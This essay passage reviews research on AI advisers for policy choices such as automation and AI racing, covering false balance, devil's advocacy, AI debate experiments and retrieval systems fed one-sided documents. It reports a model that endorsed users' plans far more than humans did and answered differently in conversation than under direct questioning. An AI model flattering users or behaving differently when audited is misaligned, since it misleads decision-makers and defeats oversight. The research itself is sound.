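### From settled science to divided experts

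Most of these experiments used questions with a known answer, such as whether the climate is changing. The best available evidence on questions that divide experts comes from Koehler's statements about automation and the minimum wage, where the paired comments did little harm. A balance rule is therefore less worrying for the parts of the automation debate that are unresolved.

Showing one comment from each side left out the 35% of economists who were uncertain about automation and wages. Koehler measured how much agreement people perceived, but not whether they wrongly thought all the economists had taken a side. An adviser should report the undecided share as well as the two sides, because the most useful thing experts can tell a minister may be that they don't yet know the answer.

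The findings on settled science do apply to some parts of the racing question. Pairing an expert who thinks China has more computing capacity than the United States with one who thinks the opposite would mislead a principal in the same way as the carbon tax comments. The remedies are harder to apply to the question of whether people can control stronger AI systems, because describing the weight of expert opinion requires a trustworthy count of experts, which is hard to get when so many of them work for developers.

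A warning about false balance could do harm on an open question. In 1958, it might have led most American officials and journalists to ignore anyone who doubted the missile gap. None of these experiments tested what such a warning does when the minority turns out to be right. Koehler also avoided issues on which participants were likely to have strong opinions, but many people who decide whether to automate or race already have them.

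### Devil's advocates and sincere dissenters

Presenting both sides can create false balance, but hearing opposition also has benefits. Since the 1970s, researchers have compared ways of building disagreement into strategic decisions. These include devil's advocacy, in which someone criticises the proposed plan, and dialectical inquiry, in which someone also proposes a rival plan. Charles Schwenk, a management researcher, pooled the experiments on both in a 1990 meta-analysis. In *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, Valacich and Schwenk summarise past research as showing that both techniques improve a group's performance compared with relying on unchallenged expert advice. This supports requiring AI advisers to include the case against their own recommendations.

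The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubts that assigned opposition works as well as sincere opposition. *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018) gives Nemeth's account of two experiments that tested this. In the first, four people sat at a table with partitions between them and discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should get. Every participant favoured a low amount. The messages they read from the other members were scripted, and in the script one member sometimes argued for a high amount. Some participants believed that this was the member's real opinion, while others read the same arguments but believed that the experimenter had asked the member to play devil's advocate.

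Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate produced more thoughts defending their original position.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then tested whether the devil's advocate's own beliefs mattered. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds and afterwards suggested as many solutions as they could. In one version, everyone knew that the devil's advocate believed her own arguments, so she differed from a sincere dissenter only because the experimenter had asked her to argue. Sincere dissent still led to more and better solutions than this or any other version of devil's advocacy.

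These findings conflict less with the research on strategy than they seem to, because Nemeth and colleagues held the arguments constant and so measured only what sincerity adds. In a ministry, the person assigned to attack the automation plan might discover that the system gets 15% of mental illness claims wrong, which is useful to know whether or not that person sincerely opposes the plan. Nemeth's two experiments also had no correct answers, so considering both sides and suggesting more solutions are only indirect signs of a better decision.

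When a minister asks an AI model for the best case against automation, the minister knows the model is playing devil's advocate. If people react to it as they did to Nemeth's role-players, the minister may end up more committed to automating. The same could happen if a balance rule requires an opposing section in every answer, since readers would soon learn that the adviser includes one whatever its assessment of the plan. This is a prediction, because the experiments involved human dissenters, and some people may never regard an AI model as sincere.

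An adviser that thinks the plan is a mistake should say so as its own view, which a rule of reticence would forbid. If it favours the plan, it could direct the minister to real opponents, such as a disability group or the assessors who handle mental illness claims, and offer to summarise their arguments in terms those opponents would accept. Pretending to agree with them might be more effective, but it would be deceptive.

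### One AI advocate or two

AI debates test whether arguments can inform people even when the arguer doesn't choose which side to take. Researchers study these debates mainly as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Participants judged whether factual claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer airborne particles than surgical masks. They then questioned either two copies of GPT-4o that argued opposite sides or a single copy that argued one side, and judged the claim again. The researchers assigned the single copy's side at random, so it argued for the truth about half the time.

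| Advice | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Two opposing advisers | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| One adviser, all sessions | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| One adviser, arguing for the truth | 61.9% | 83.9% |
| One adviser, arguing for a falsehood | 60.9% | 37.4% |

The bottom two rows combine figures that Rahman and colleagues give separately for advisers who agreed and disagreed with the participant's first answer. Overall, the single adviser changed more answers than the debate did but made people no more accurate, so how often advice changes people's answers is a poor measure of its quality. People with mainstream views did 15 points better after a debate than after hearing one adviser. For the sceptics, the difference was about 5 points and could be due to chance.

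The debates also made people's confidence more realistic. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false). Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Participants scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after hearing a single adviser, which is worse than if they had always answered 50%.

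This is strong evidence against an adviser that argues for a random side, but nobody proposes to build one. Suppose that people responded in the same way to an adviser that was right with probability a. The share of correct answers would then be

0.839a + 0.374(1 − a)

This exceeds the debate's 70.1% once a is above about 70%. An adviser that was right 90% of the time would bring people to about 79%. The comparison is rough, because people might learn how far to trust such an adviser, and a candid one would also admit when it was unsure. Still, the experiment and the calculations about captured advisers both support the conclusion that hearing both sides protects people from an unreliable adviser but can lower their accuracy if the adviser is usually right.

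In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a newer test with 507 people and less familiar topics, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each person read a single exchange. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each took three turns of up to 100 words. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% after a single adviser argued for one answer. The improvement is encouraging, but each question had only two possible answers, so 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Combining several people's judgements by weighted vote did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

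Carro and colleagues also asked some people about a related point that the debate hadn't covered. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. They describe this as a transferable benefit, but the increase was not statistically significant in their own test. A minister who reads a good debate about error rates may be no better prepared for a related question about automation.

Debate helped AI judges much less reliably. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. On this evidence, a ministry with two opposing reports should have a person read them rather than have a cheaper model pick the winner.

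Both studies compared one advocate with two. Neither included a single adviser that explains both sides, with or without giving its own assessment, although a balance rule would have to choose between those two formats.

### Advice that people rate highly

Many decisions depend partly on values, so they have no correct answer to score. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied one such decision in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided in advance how much of any winnings to give to the Against Malaria Foundation. Some first discussed the choice with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some had no advice. The final sample was 572 people, including the human advisers.

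People rated the AI adviser as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, by about 0.9 standard deviations or more on each measure. It also wrote about eight times as many words. Yet average donations were £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 without advice, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The experiment was too small to show that AI advice has no effect; on the published figures, it could have lowered donations by as much as £10 or raised them slightly.

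The ratings are a reason to be cautious about judging advice by people's approval of it. In the PARETO study, approval of an answer was correlated with trust in the model. Maier and colleagues show that even very high trust does not always change what people do. Because a donation has no correct size, nobody can say whether trust should have changed how much people gave.

The AI adviser's behaviour may explain some of the result. When the researchers asked the model directly how to divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation, it suggested an average of only £36.70, almost the same as the £35.90 human advisers suggested. It also endorsed the participant's plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. Maier and colleagues conclude that the model had adapted to the person it was talking to.

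An auditor who asked this model one direct question would have expected it to urge everyone to give everything away. An AI adviser on automation might similarly recommend caution in a test, then end up supporting a minister's plan during a ten-minute conversation. The auditor would therefore need to test whole conversations with people who already lean one way.

### Do models retreat into false balance?

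Cheon (2026), in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, tested whether models present settled science as an open debate to please sceptical users. The study covered 135,000 answers about climate change, vaccines and evolution from three small open-weight models. The questions stayed the same while the user sounded neutral, concerned, mildly sceptical or strongly sceptical. None of the models shifted towards false balance. Llama used nearly three times as much language asserting the scientific consensus about climate change when the user was strongly sceptical. Qwen softened its tone but kept its position, and Mistral hardly changed.

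Mistral's steadiness is less reassuring than it looks, because its internal state seems to have barely reflected the user's doubts. Cheon tried to tell from each model's internal state whether the user was neutral or strongly sceptical, which worked perfectly for Llama and Qwen but only 72% of the time for Mistral.

Llama was mostly firm, but it rebutted vaccine myths slightly less strongly when the user was sceptical. Over five turns of growing scepticism about climate change, it corrected myths more firmly but stated the basic facts less firmly. All three models are far less capable than today's best, so the study is weak evidence of how a current adviser would behave. But it shows that a model can pass a test with one question on one topic and still become less firm in a longer conversation or on another subject.

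False balance can also come from the system around a model. Many AI advisers search for documents and base their answers on what they find. In *Factual Yet One-Sided*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) added accurate but one-sided documents to such a system's sources on 210 controversial questions. All four models tested shifted their answers towards the side the documents favoured. To counter this, the researchers added a filter that gives the model a fixed quota of two supporting documents, two opposing ones and one neutral one, along with an instruction to avoid bias. Together, these changes moved the answers back towards the middle.

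To measure slant, Yang and colleagues score each answer as +1 if it supports the proposition, 0 if it is neutral and −1 if it opposes it, then average the scores:

s = (sum of the scores) ÷ (number of answers scored)

An average score near zero counts as balanced, but a system whose answers strongly supported half the propositions and strongly opposed the other half would also average zero. The score also doesn't measure whether any answer is correct, which is defensible for these questions because both sides have real arguments.

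The quota would create false balance if it were applied to a settled question. Suppose a search about the benefits system found 17 documents confirming that it does worse on mental illness claims and three disputing this. The model would be given two of each. The quota does protect against a company that floods the internet with articles, because articles beyond the second get no space. But a tobacco company in the 1960s would have needed only two documents to fill its side. Someone therefore has to decide whether a question is open before applying the quota.

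### An experiment on real decisions

These experiments measure beliefs about experts, answers to factual questions, numbers of ideas and gifts to charity. None measures whether advice improved a real decision to automate or to race, and how well any of these measures predicts a minister's choice is unknown.

A better experiment on automation could use real proposals that were about to go to trial. Officials who make such decisions, but don't work on those projects, would read each proposal and choose whether to go ahead, wait or automate only part of the work. Because the trials would happen anyway, the researchers would later learn how each system performed, including the ones that participants had rejected. An AI adviser also couldn't have seen the results in its training data, because the trials wouldn't have happened yet.

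Each official would get the same facts in one of five formats:

| Format | What it would test |
|---|---|
| The facts alone | How well officials decide without an adviser |
| Both cases, with no assessment | A strict balance rule |
| Both cases, then a forecast and a recommendation | A balance rule that permits candid advice |
| A forecast and a recommendation only | Candid advice without the opposing case |
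| Two advisers arguing opposite sides | Competing advocates |

The researchers would tell half the officials that the ministry will wait unless they approve the plan, and the other half that it will go ahead unless they object, because the same inconclusive report can have opposite effects on the two groups. Some recommendations should come from an adviser that favours automation whatever the evidence, to find out which format best protects people from such an adviser. The officials would estimate the probability of success before and after reading the advice, and would earn more if their choices turned out well.

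If officials chose correctly 65% of the time with one format and 75% with another, the researchers would need about 330 independent decisions in each format to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Five formats would take about 1,650 decisions, and comparing the two defaults would take more. Several governments could share the cost of a study this large. Its main weakness is that officials deciding about someone else's project have less to lose than the minister responsible for it.

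No similar experiment could test real decisions to race, because researchers can't assign governments to different advisers and observe which ones lose control of an AI system. They could run war games in which two teams each have an adviser, and count how often each format of advice leads both teams to speed up. But the designers would base the players' rewards on their assumptions about the dangers, so researchers could learn how advice changes behaviour but not whether racing is wise.

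Researchers could test accuracy by using disguised history. They could rewrite the intelligence available in 1958 as a dispute between two invented countries and ask officials how many missiles the rival would have three years later. They could compare the answers with the roughly four launchers the Soviet Union turned out to have, and record whether each format led officials to build more missiles or to send a satellite first. They would also need cases in which the alarm was justified, because otherwise the format that made people most complacent would score best.
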